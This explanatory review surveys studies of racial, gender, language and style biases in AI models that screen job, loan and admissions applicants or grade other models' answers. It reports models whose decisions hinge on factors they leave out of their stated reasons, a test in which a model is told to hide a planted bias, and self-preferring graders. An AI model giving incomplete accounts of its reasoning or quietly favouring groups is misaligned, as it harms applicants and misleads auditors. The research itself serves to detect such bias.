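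At first sight, the direction of the gap depends more on the task than on the model's age. Both mortgage studies found gaps in favour of white applicants or neighbourhoods, including in models from 2024, while most hiring audits of models from the same period found the opposite. Some models were tested on both tasks. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the largest such gap among their 14 models, and had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test.

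But those two tests also differed in their cues, prompts and applicant pools. One used names, which suggest something about the applicant, while the other used the percentage of minority residents, which describes the neighbours. The results for GPT-3.5 show how much can vary even when the task stays the same.

| What GPT-3.5 did | How the prompt conveyed race | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rated teachers from 1 to 5 | Name, with other details such as college | Black applicants |
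| Chose applicants for phone screens | Name | White applicants |
| Wrote hiring emails | First name | White applicants, by a margin within chance |
| Recommended mortgage decisions | Stated race | White applicants |
| Answered Huijzer and Chen's 70 requests | Stated background | African Americans |

The difference between hiring and lending cannot explain the whole pattern, because the first three rows are all hiring tasks and their results differ. The prompts in the last two rows both state the applicant's group and both cover mortgages, yet the overall gaps run in opposite directions. Huijzer and Chen's prompts set out arguments for and against in prose, while Bowen and colleagues' prompts listed figures. Part of the difference may also come from the model version, since OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 under one name.

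The studies also differed in whether their prompts included an instruction about discrimination. Karvonen and Marks always included one, but Bowen and colleagues' main prompt did not. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", its approval gap disappeared and its interest-rate gap fell by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues found similar instructions less reliable. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Instructions may therefore explain some of the conflict, but they did not produce an average approval gap in favour of minorities in either mortgage study.

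### What changes the gap most

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. When Karvonen and Marks changed only the context, one model's racial gap rose by 9 points. Gao and colleagues changed only the model, and found a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names with one model and 3.0 points in favour of Black names with another. Agarwal and colleagues gave four models the same applications, and the approval gap ranged from almost zero to an average of 12 points.

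*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) is the closest equivalent for a change of task. Nguyen and Tan gave two small models invented profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested race. The university profiles listed grades, activities and recommendation letters, and the job profiles listed experience, degree and referrals. The table shows the percentage of applicants that Gemma 2B accepted.

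| Task | White | Asian | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 62.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| Hiring | 69.5 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 |

The groups rank in the same order in both tasks, although Latino and Black applicants are too close to rank in hiring. The gap between white and Black applicants is 12.3 points in admissions and 7.5 in hiring. The other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, favoured Asian and Latino applicants over Black and white ones in both tasks, but its bias was nearly twice as large in hiring as in admissions. In this experiment, the groups that did best differed between models, and switching tasks mostly affected the size of the gaps.

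The sizes of these gaps are not typical, because Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced a racial gap. How the prompt indicated race also mattered more than the task. When the admissions prompt stated the applicant's race, Gemma accepted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of white ones, but it favored white applicants when the prompt gave only names.

Other studies that tested several tasks with one method also found few reversals. Arcuschin and colleagues found race and gender gaps in the same direction in hiring, lending and admissions, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in hiring, lending or triage. Together with Tamkin and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that changing only the subject of a decision seldom reverses a gap. The clear reversals appear when comparing studies that also differed in the content of the applications, the demographic cue and the instructions.

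That distinction does little to help a bank that wants to rely on an employer's audit, because real lending prompts would also contain different information, instructions and cues from real hiring prompts. A hiring result is a reason to test for a gap in lending, but it is a poor guide to which group that gap will favour.

### Whether a shared cause inside the model would help

If one internal feature of a model produced its race and gender gaps in every task, auditors could study that feature directly and more easily predict whether gaps found in one task would appear in another. Karvonen and Marks looked for such features in open models, whose internal calculations researchers can read and change.

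A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Karvonen and Marks located and neutralized race in four steps:

1. They ran prompts with Black and white names through the model and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
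2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction for race.
3. They measured where each group's average lay along that direction and took the midpoint.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction and left everything else alone.

Suppose activations along the race direction average 6 for Black names and 2 for white names. The researchers' method moves every activation to the midpoint, 4, so one at 5.5 drops by 1.5 and one at 2.5 rises by 1.5. The model can then no longer use differences along that direction. The researchers did the same for gender.

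In four open models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It worked with two companies' descriptions and with the rule to accept only the top 10%. It also worked when the model could infer race from an affiliation with Howard or Georgetown University, even though the directions came from names. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

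The researchers derived the directions from prompts in Tamkin and colleagues' mixed set of decisions, so what they learned there carried over to résumés. They did not test the fix on loans or admissions. Even if it worked there, the gaps might not transfer. The fix moves everyone to the midpoint, which removes advantages as well as penalties, so it could work in both hiring and lending even if a model favoured Black applicants in one and white applicants in the other.

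Nguyen and Tan found much less generalization. They searched Gemma's activations for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions in which swapping two applicants' values changes the decision the way swapping their names would. They then replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average across races. They scored the effect by taking the standard deviation of the decisions for the same profile across four races, averaging it over profiles and multiplying by 100. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and 50 is the maximum.

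Debiasing with the race subspace found in admissions decisions cut Gemma's bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. Nguyen and Tan count this as a success, but deleting 500 random directions lowered the score to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race. When the researchers changed the admissions profile from prose to a bulleted list, the intervention made Gemma reject almost everyone. In LLaMA, it did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

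Differences in method may explain the different results, but neither study shows which difference matters. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from many kinds of decisions and edited every layer of models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Nguyen and Tan trained on one kind of prompt and edited a single layer of much smaller models.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three open models for individual neurons that respond to race, using toxic statements about minorities and notes about hospital patients. Some neurons corresponded to group labels, and others to countries, languages or surnames. In the patient notes, direct mentions of Black patients corresponded to words such as "African", and indirect mentions, such as a country of origin, to "Haiti" and "Caribbean".

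Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of selected neurons, which changed some biased predictions but left substantial bias. This is evidence against a simple mechanism that controls the effect of race in every task. The tasks could still share a cause of bias, because the selected neurons came only from the last four layers and a shared cause could involve many more neurons.

A shared cause might also be something other than race or gender. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by comparing activations for statements by experts and novices, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Pushing a model's activations towards expertise made its answers to work questions more complex. The same direction also affected hiring in a version of Karvonen and Marks's résumé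 task. Gemma 2 2B hired 49.6% of applicants normally, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise and 24.8% when pushed away from it.

Fuentes and Mueller then measured how a person's group affected the model's position along this direction. In both tasks, the internal measure sometimes differed between groups even though the model's outputs showed no disparity. A model could therefore pass a hiring audit with equal hiring rates while representing one group as more competent, and that difference could affect its decisions in another task.

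This is a reason to be cautious about clearing a model, but it is not yet a way to predict gaps. Deliberately changing a model's internal state can shift it much more than the natural differences between groups do, so an internal difference may never change a decision. The pattern also varied by model. Gemma 2 2B gave white and Black people higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian people, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income people. Race and gender had little effect on the complexity of the answers, but income affected it across the models. An auditor who used New York's list of race, ethnicity and sex would not have tested income.

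## Whether biases outside the list matter, and whether they carry over

A fixed list can leave out many factors besides income. An auditor can't test every feature of a résumé or loan application that might sway a model, and guessing which ones matter is unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having one language model read applications and propose factors, which they then tested on the models they were auditing. They did this in hiring, lending and university admissions, so their results bear on how large the biases missed by a fixed list are and whether those biases reappear in other tasks.

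### A search that starts without a list

The hiring data were 1,336 résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. The 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications were synthetic. For each task, the researchers followed the same steps:

1. They sorted the applications into 10 clusters of similar texts and took three from each cluster.
2. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 examples and proposed factors that might sway a biased person. It did not see any of the audited models' decisions.
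3. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two versions of each application, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened or removed it.
4. GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs per factor on whether anything else relevant had changed. The researchers kept the factor only if at least 75% of its pairs passed.
5. They dropped any factor that the audited model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. They later applied the same limit to pairs where the decision had changed.
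6. They tested the remaining factors in stages, starting with about 200 applications and adding more each time.

The quality check in step 4 removed 42% of all factors and 65% of the hiring factors. Résumé length failed the check because the shortened versions lost achievements as well as words. A model could therefore be biased towards long résumés, and this search would miss it.

Step 5 restricts the results to unverbalized biases, which are not necessarily the largest. Living near the job raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, but the model always cited location, so the results omit this factor. The filter is useful for an auditor checking whether a model's explanations are complete, but not for one who wants to know everything that changes a decision.

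### McNemar's test on the religion result

The religion result from Claude's loan decisions shows how the researchers separated a bias from chance. Each application has one of four outcomes: approval in both versions, rejection in both, approval only with a minority religion (b), or approval only with a majority religion (c). McNemar's test ignores the applications with the same decision in both versions, because they give no sign of which religion the model favours. It compares the other two counts:

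- z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If religion made no difference, a changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, and z would usually fall between −2 and 2.

For the 3.7-point gap, Arcuschin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000009, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if religion had no effect. They don't report b and c, but the other figures imply them:

- b − c = 0.037 × 2,500 = 92.5
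- z = 4.91, the value that corresponds to the p-value
- b + c = (92.5 / 4.91)² ≈ 355
- b ≈ 224 and c ≈ 131

By this calculation, about 355 decisions (14% of the total) changed, 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 in favour of the majority one. Each model answered each version only once, so some of these changes are random, but random changes should favour each religion about equally often.

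The actual counts may be smaller, because the results table marks this test as ending early and the 95% interval for the gap (0.4 to 7.0 points) is wider than the researchers' method could produce from 2,500 pairs. Claude's test of ethnicity used 1,490 applications. If this test used the same number, the same gap and p-value would correspond to about 126 changed decisions, split 91 to 35. The evidence that religion matters would be just as strong, because the p-value is the same.

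The intervals are also wider than necessary because the researchers used a method designed for two separate groups of applicants, even though each application serves as its own comparison. This helps explain why 17 of the 52 reported biases have intervals that include zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test.

That test was strict because the researchers corrected for the number of factors. After the filter on stated reasons, they tested 84 factors in Claude's loan run, so each needed a p-value below 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of false positives, so the researchers set a higher bar for early stages. In this run, z had to exceed about 6.9 after a quarter of the applications but only 3.4 at the end. They also dropped a factor once its estimated probability of reaching significance fell below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third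 of the cost. The project cost $5,043 in model fees, or about $97 per bias found.

To check that the search works, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans based on a particular factor. When they told it to hide the bias, the search found it in 34 of 40 cases and always identified its direction. When they told it to state the bias openly, the filter correctly removed all 40 cases. The planted biases are much easier to detect than a natural one because the hidden instructions told the model to "always" approve one group and reject the other, so these results don't show that the search can reliably find a gap of 2 or 3 points.

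### What the search found in seven models

The table lists the unverbalized biases in each model.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Race | Gender, English proficiency, formal tone | Race |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gender | English proficiency, formal tone | Race |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gender | Gender, English proficiency | Gender |
| GPT-4.1 | Gender, race | Gender | Gender, race |
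| Grok 4.1 Fast | Race | Gender | None |
| QwQ-32B | Gender, race, Spanish fluency | Gender, race | Gender |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gender, race | Race, religion | Race |

Biases outside the usual list were about as large as those on it. Fluent English raised loan approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points, formal tone raised them by 3.3 to 4.4, and Spanish fluency raised QwQ's hiring rate by 4.0. The race, gender and religion gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. If gaps of that size matter, an audit limited to protected attributes would have missed other biases that matter.

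All 22 gender results favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity results, which include Claude's religion result, favoured minorities. These totals exclude Grok's three results, which ran in the same directions. They also count some biases more than once. For example, the search tested gender in several ways, and Claude's hiring decisions alone account for four of the 22 gender results. Counting one result per model and task leaves 12 for gender and 10 for race or ethnicity, all in the same directions, which is still strong evidence that the direction carries over.

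Hidden gaps appeared less consistently. Only Gemini, GPT-4.1 and QwQ had an unverbalized gender bias in all three tasks, and only Claude had an unverbalized racial one. But a factor's absence from the table does not show that the model ignored it. The label "n.s." covers both factors that were not significant and factors that nobody proposed for that model. A factor may also be missing because the model cited it too often for it to pass the filter.

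Because of that filter, Grok's empty cell in admissions reflects its openness about race, not equal treatment. For one race-related factor, Grok cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, writing, for example, that an applicant's likely minority status "adds diversity value". GPT-4.1 had a measurable bias on the same factor but cited race in only 6.0% of its ordinary responses. The filter is also imperfect, since Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background in a loan decision but called it irrelevant.

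Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but say they have no direct evidence of this. They also warn that the direction of the bias could partly reflect the applications. All their hiring decisions were for one software engineering job, so they cannot say whether the models would favour women for nursing jobs.

Outside these three tasks, the direction of bias for a protected attribute can change. When Arcuschin and colleagues added religion to loan applications, GPT-3.5 approved applicants described as Muslim 5.7 points more often than those described as Jewish, and 4.2 points more often than those described as Buddhist. An auditor who knew only the earlier finding that GPT models associated Muslims with violence would have predicted the opposite direction. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the task or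 from fine-tuning for fairness in financial decisions.

### Whether language and tone carry over

The search found Spanish fluency only in hiring, and English proficiency and formal tone only in loans. Since o3 had read different applications for each task, it might not have proposed these factors for the other tasks, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested each one there by hand. The table gives the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

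| Factor | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish fluency | Original finding: +4.0 in QwQ-32B | −0.5, not significant (p = 0.77) | +4.8, not significant (p = 0.19) |
| English proficiency | +21.5, significant but openly cited | Original finding: +2.1 to +4.8 in both Gemma models and Gemini | Cited too often, so removed before testing |
| Formal writing | −1.3, not significant (p = 0.15) | Original finding: +2.3 to +4.4 in both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-32B | Cited too often, so removed before testing |

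They conclude that audits with predefined categories, "transferred unchanged across tasks", would miss several of the biases they found. The table gives only limited support for this.

QwQ showed a bias related to Spanish fluency in hiring. The loan test found no such bias, but the table's caption lists the model tested as Gemma 3 12B, while the accompanying text says the models matched those in the original findings. If the caption is correct, the null result doesn't show that QwQ's bias is limited to hiring.

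The admissions result for Spanish is inconclusive. The estimated effect is 4.8 points, larger than the 4.0-point effect that was significant in hiring. Its p-value of 0.19 is possible only if the test used fewer than about 800 pairs, and probably far fewer, compared with 1,175 in hiring. According to the caption, the model openly cited Spanish fluency in admissions, but the table lists the effect only as not significant. Whichever description is right, the test does not show that Spanish fluency is irrelevant to admissions.

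The effect of English proficiency carried over from loans to hiring, where it changed decisions by 21.5 points, more than four times its largest effect on loans. The model concealed this factor in loans but cited English in 79% of its hiring responses. An auditor who found the factor in loans and added it to the list before auditing hiring would have found the largest effect in the table. A list of race, gender and religion would have missed it in both tasks, so the list's main weakness was that it was too short.

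The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is formal writing, which favoured applicants in loans but had a small, non-significant effect in the opposite direction in hiring. This comparison is incomplete because the table does not name the model used in the hiring test. The two removals in admissions do not show the size of an effect, because the filter acted before any test. Models discussed applicants' attributes so freely in that task that it removed 78% to 87% of all factors.

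### Repeated searches and small effects

Failing to find a bias in a second task is weak evidence that it is absent there if the same search often misses it in the first task. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search on Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. They found a gender bias in all five runs, biases involving English proficiency and formal tone in four runs each, and a bias towards ethnic minorities in only two. No run reversed the direction of an earlier result. A single search is therefore stronger evidence when it finds a bias than when it doesn't.

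Another rerun suggests that whether a factor is detected depends partly on chance. The researchers took nine hiring factors, wrote three new sets of versions for each and tested them on Gemma 3 12B with all 1,336 résumés, without the filter or early stopping. The four factors previously counted as biases, including race and Spanish fluency, changed acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the five that were not, including basic software skills and willingness to relocate.

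Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline findings. This strictness is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found. A factor is more likely to pass a strict test when chance has enlarged its measured effect. For instance, Spanish fluency raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 5.0 points in an initial test on 200 résumés, but by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points in the three larger reruns.

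An open search over many factors can also miss biases that testing a short list would detect. Researchers using a benchmark called SALT found that models favored women and African Americans in debates and career advice. Arcuschin and colleagues tested one of those models, Gemma 2 9B, on loans and found no significant demographic biases, which they interpret as a sign that bias depends on the task. But they tested 281 factors, so a result needed a p-value below 0.00018 to count as significant. Women gained 2.2 points (p = 0.003) and African Americans gained 1.8 (p = 0.002), both in the same direction as in the SALT study. With a list of ten factors set in advance, the threshold would have been 0.005 and both results would have passed. Open searches may therefore be most useful for suggesting additions to a list, which an auditor can then test separately.

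### Which factors are legitimate

Arcuschin and colleagues let the auditor decide whether a factor is a bias or a sensible criterion. Spanish fluency is a borderline case. The job description did not ask for it, but some of the altered résumés also included new experience translating technical documents, which an employer could reasonably value.

The researchers tested four languages on 200 résumés with four models to find out whether the models valued languages in general. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French changed it by −0.5 to 2.0 points, German by −2.5 to 1.0 and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5. The researchers think the pattern fits an ethnic or cultural preference better than a general preference for people who speak several languages. But none of the four effects passed the full series of tests, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

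The rewriting can also change more than an application's formality. In one pair of loan applications, both ask for money for a holiday. The casual version says the applicant wants to relax and have a good time, while the formal one calls the holiday much needed and mentions the applicant's family. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, but the more sympathetic reason for borrowing could partly explain the difference.

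A more general problem is that adding almost anything favourable to a résumé may help a little. In the reruns of the nine hiring factors, the version that strengthened the factor did better in all 27 tests, even when the factor was as unremarkable as basic software skills. This would not explain the gender result, because acceptance rose when the researchers strengthened signs that the applicant was a woman and fell when they strengthened signs that the applicant was a man. They tested Spanish, English proficiency and formal tone in only one direction.

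English proficiency raises a harder fairness question in lending, where national origin is a protected attribute. Many applicants who make frequent errors in English will be immigrants, so an auditor who found a gap by proficiency would need to check whether the model was indirectly penalizing applicants for their national origin.

### Style biases in models that grade text

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models, and researchers who study these graders have long kept their own lists of biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, started with seven known ones, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that cite authorities. They then expanded the list automatically:

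1. A second model rewrote wrong answers to include one of the known biases, while trying to keep them wrong.
2. The grader compared each rewritten answer with a correct one, and explained its choice.
3. When the grader chose the wrong answer, the researchers asked it to explain further. The second model then looked for new biases in these explanations and merged similar ones.
4. The researchers tested each new bias on 620 pairs of answers about coding, general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They kept it if the grader's error rate rose, and used the longer list to begin another round.

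Up to four rounds yielded 14 to 48 biases for each of seven graders. The rewritten answers raised the average error rate by 11.1 points in mathematics and by 5.5 to 6.8 in the other subjects. The table shows how many percentage points some of the biases added to the error rate of one grader, Qwen3-8B.

| Bias towards answers with | Coding | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
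| Greater length | +6.9 | +6.3 | +1.6 | +11.9 |
| Educational value | +15.1 | +6.8 | +6.9 | +11.9 |
| Attractive formatting | +1.4 | +3.5 | +1.6 | +7.9 |
| Stereotypes | +4.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | +6.1 |

The three style biases raised errors in every subject, so their direction carried over, but their size varied. The coding figures are especially imprecise, since their steps of about 1.4 points imply only about 73 pairs.

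The number of biases is less informative than it looks. Lai and colleagues kept a candidate bias if it increased errors at all, so one with no effect would pass about half the time. One bias they kept for Qwen3-8B raised its overall error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three answers out of 620. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the grader with all 48 biases, was wrong 48.6% of the time before any rewriting, barely better than guessing. Several of its biases also overlap, such as preferences for "actionable" answers and for answers that recommend action.

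In a separate experiment, Lai and colleagues started with five social biases instead, including gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes and names. After one round on three graders, the new biases they found were mostly preferences for length, detail and complexity, and almost none were social. They take this as some evidence that social biases barely affect grading. But the graded answers came from tests of conversation, safety, coding and reasoning, which rarely require the grader to judge a person. The method also relies on the grader's explanations, so it could miss the kind of bias Arcuschin and colleagues looked for, which affects a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations.

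Still, the experiment illustrates that the useful list of biases to audit depends on what the model is judging. Race and gender are essential categories when a model judges applicants, but they are of little use when it marks mathematics answers. Some style factors matter in both settings. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's grading was biased toward formal language, and the same preference affected loan decisions in three other models.

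Style preferences vary between models too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with the same content in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. An auditor who tested only GPT-4o might have left formatting off the list for every model.

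### Preference for AI-written résumés

No list of protected attributes includes whether an applicant used AI to write the application, a more recent style factor in hiring. Researchers had found that models grading benchmark answers tend to prefer their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether the same preference affects hiring.

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new version of the opening summary, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the other sections. The researchers randomized the order and asked the models to keep their summaries to a typical length.

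Xu and colleagues measured the preference as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. After controlling for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, they found scores of 67 to 82 points for the five larger models. GPT-4o's score of 82 means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. In a smaller check, three models also preferred their own summaries when human reviewers had preferred the original.

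These figures are much larger than the race and gender gaps in most hiring audits, partly because the models had to choose between two descriptions of the same person. In a somewhat more realistic simulation, a model shortlisted four résumés from a pool of ten, with one human-written and one AI-written version for each of five candidates. Across 24 occupations, candidates who had used the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

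The preference had the same direction in all 24 occupations, but it was strongest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and weakest in fields such as agriculture. This is evidence that a style bias can carry over from one job to another, and from grading answers to screening applicants, although its size changes. Xu and colleagues did not test loans or admissions, so their results do not show that lenders or universities would see the same effect. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also lists AI-polished writing and layout among the factors that made screening results least stable.

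When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, the preference score fell from 79 points to 30 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Letting each model vote alongside two small models with little preference for their own writing cut the scores to between 23 and 30.

The results are less clear on whether models prefer their own writing or AI writing in general. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study of models choosing between texts and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. If that holds in hiring, an auditor could test for this bias with text from any capable model. If models favour their own writing, the auditor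 would need to collect samples from each model that applicants are likely to use and repeat the test whenever the employer changed its screening model.

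## Whether names, dialect and stated identity test the same thing

An applicant's race can affect a model's decision only through cues in the text, and those cues differ by task. A résumé has a name at the top, a loan file has an address, and an admissions essay may contain dialect or a life story. An auditor who swaps names on résumés tests only one of these cues. If the model's decisions change with dialect but not with names, the audit will miss a racial gap in admissions.

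Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit and Nguyen and Tan's admissions test each found that the same model showed different racial gaps when race was stated than when it was signaled by a name. Changing the dialect also changes the text that the model is judging, whereas changing a name or stated race leaves the rest of the application the same.

### The same content in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong demonstration that dialect alone can change a model's decisions. The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They put each version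 into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The prompts never mentioned race. They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who write differently often write about different things too, and the results were broadly the same.

When the possible answers were occupations, the models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The researchers also set up two imaginary trials in which the tweet was the only evidence.

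| Decision | African American English | Standard American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict the defendant of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Sentence a murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

A tweet is hardly evidence of a crime, so the models had almost no relevant information. The gaps could be much smaller with a real court file.

An audit that names a racial group can miss bias against that group's dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named the group, but associated African American English only with negative ones, such as "lazy". On a scale from −2 to 2, the average for the named group rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, while the average for the dialect rose only from −1.1 to −1.0. An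 audit that named the group would have recorded a large improvement that did not extend to the dialect.

### Newer models

Ten of the twelve models in that study were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are much older than today's chatbots. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested both names and dialect on 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 211 short biographies that differed only in the name, and about 15 short introductions written in both dialects.

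All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But all 19 rated people as less hireable when the introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points. The two experiments used different texts, which may explain part of the difference. Both cues lowered the models' ratings of self-discipline, by 6.0 points for Black names and 14.8 for the dialect.

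Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for the well-known test of names on applications but did not correct for less visible cues. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study measured only the models' answers, not how developers trained them.

Dialect overlaps with formality and English proficiency, so an employer might defend part of the gap in a job that involves writing. But 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent, which is harder to defend when both versions have the same content.

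The format of the test matters for dialect as it does for names. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the paired tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the Standard American English version more favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions together, its average effect size rose by 52%. Because the models rated tweets rather than making decisions about people, the results show that the bias persists but not how much it would affect hiring or lending decisions.

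### Naming a dialect and using it

Hofmann and colleagues found less bias when the prompt named the group. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found more. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic. One version of the prompt stated that one person writes in standard German and the other in a dialect. The other version showed a passage by each person, taken from 350 Wikipedia texts in dialect and their standard German translations.

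The models then wrote short profiles of the two people and made recommendations, such as which one should talk to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to a recruiter for farmworkers. The researchers scored the decisions as follows:

- bias = share of stereotypical decisions − share of counter-stereotypical decisions

Naming the dialect and using it gave significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons across models and traits, and naming produced more bias in 88% of cases. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on education tasks, meaning it made the stereotypical choice 96.5% of the time. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 when given only the passages.

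These scores are so high partly because the model had to match two people with two options and had little information about either person. In a related test of word associations, standard German with random errors produced less bias than dialect did on every trait except friendliness, so difficulty in reading the passages does not explain the bias alone.

The German and American results conflict less directly than they appear to, because Hofmann and colleagues named an ethnic group, while Bui and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers have worked to remove negative statements about African Americans, but may have paid little attention to statements about people who write in Bavarian. Kondapally and colleagues also named the dialect instead of the group, and this increased bias in two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. "Stated identity" therefore covers at least two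 cues, and an auditor cannot assume that a model will respond to both in the same way.

### How far the cues agree

Two studies compared several cues for the same groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) covered age, gender and race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) covered race and gender, and included dialect as a cue. In both studies, the cues described the user asking the question, not an applicant.

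| | Weeber and colleagues | Tonneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Names and stated identity, each placed in the system prompt or the user's message; chat histories written by people or by models | Names, stated identity, chat histories, dialect |
| Tasks | Advice on health, law, benefits, politics and salary; checking medical claims; judging personal disputes; writing about politics | Advice on health, law and salary |
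| Models | 7 | 3 |
| What they correlated | The answers | The change in each answer when they added the cue |
| Agreement between types of cue | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.84 between names and stated identity; about 0.7 between chat histories and other cues; 0.49 between dialect and other cues |

The first set of correlations is higher largely because it includes differences between questions that don't depend on the cue. If a model recommends a high salary for an engineer and a low one for a cashier, its answers will correlate strongly across cues even if each cue shifts them differently. The second set removes these differences by subtracting the answer the model gave without a cue.

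The correlation of 0.49 probably exaggerates how different dialect is. Tonneau and colleagues averaged the answers to each question over 100 Black names from each list, but had only one dialect version of each question. The dialect results therefore contain more random variation, which lowers the correlation.

They also found a correlation of 0.98 between the answers for Black and white users with the same cue, compared with 0.66 between the answers for the same group with different cues. They conclude that the cue affects the model more than the group does. But a constant gap between groups doesn't lower a correlation. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to each Black user than to the matching white user, the correlation would still be 1.

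Weeber and colleagues compared model answers across groups in 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. The answers differed significantly in 1 combination when a name appeared in the system prompt, in 9 when the prompt included a human chat history, and in 20 when users stated their identity. The last figure may be high because a user who volunteers such information can seem to want a tailored answer. An auditor who tested only names in the system prompt would have come close to clearing the models, even though stated identity produced differences in most combinations.

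Tonneau and colleagues also found that in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. The result for gender was the same. This count overstates the conflict, because two tiny gaps on either side of zero were enough if their 95% intervals did not overlap. The direction of the racial gap for a single cue differed from that of the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. Names rarely differed from the majority, while dialect did in 6 of the 9 combinations. The majority is not necessarily right, though, and real applications may contain a cue from the minority.

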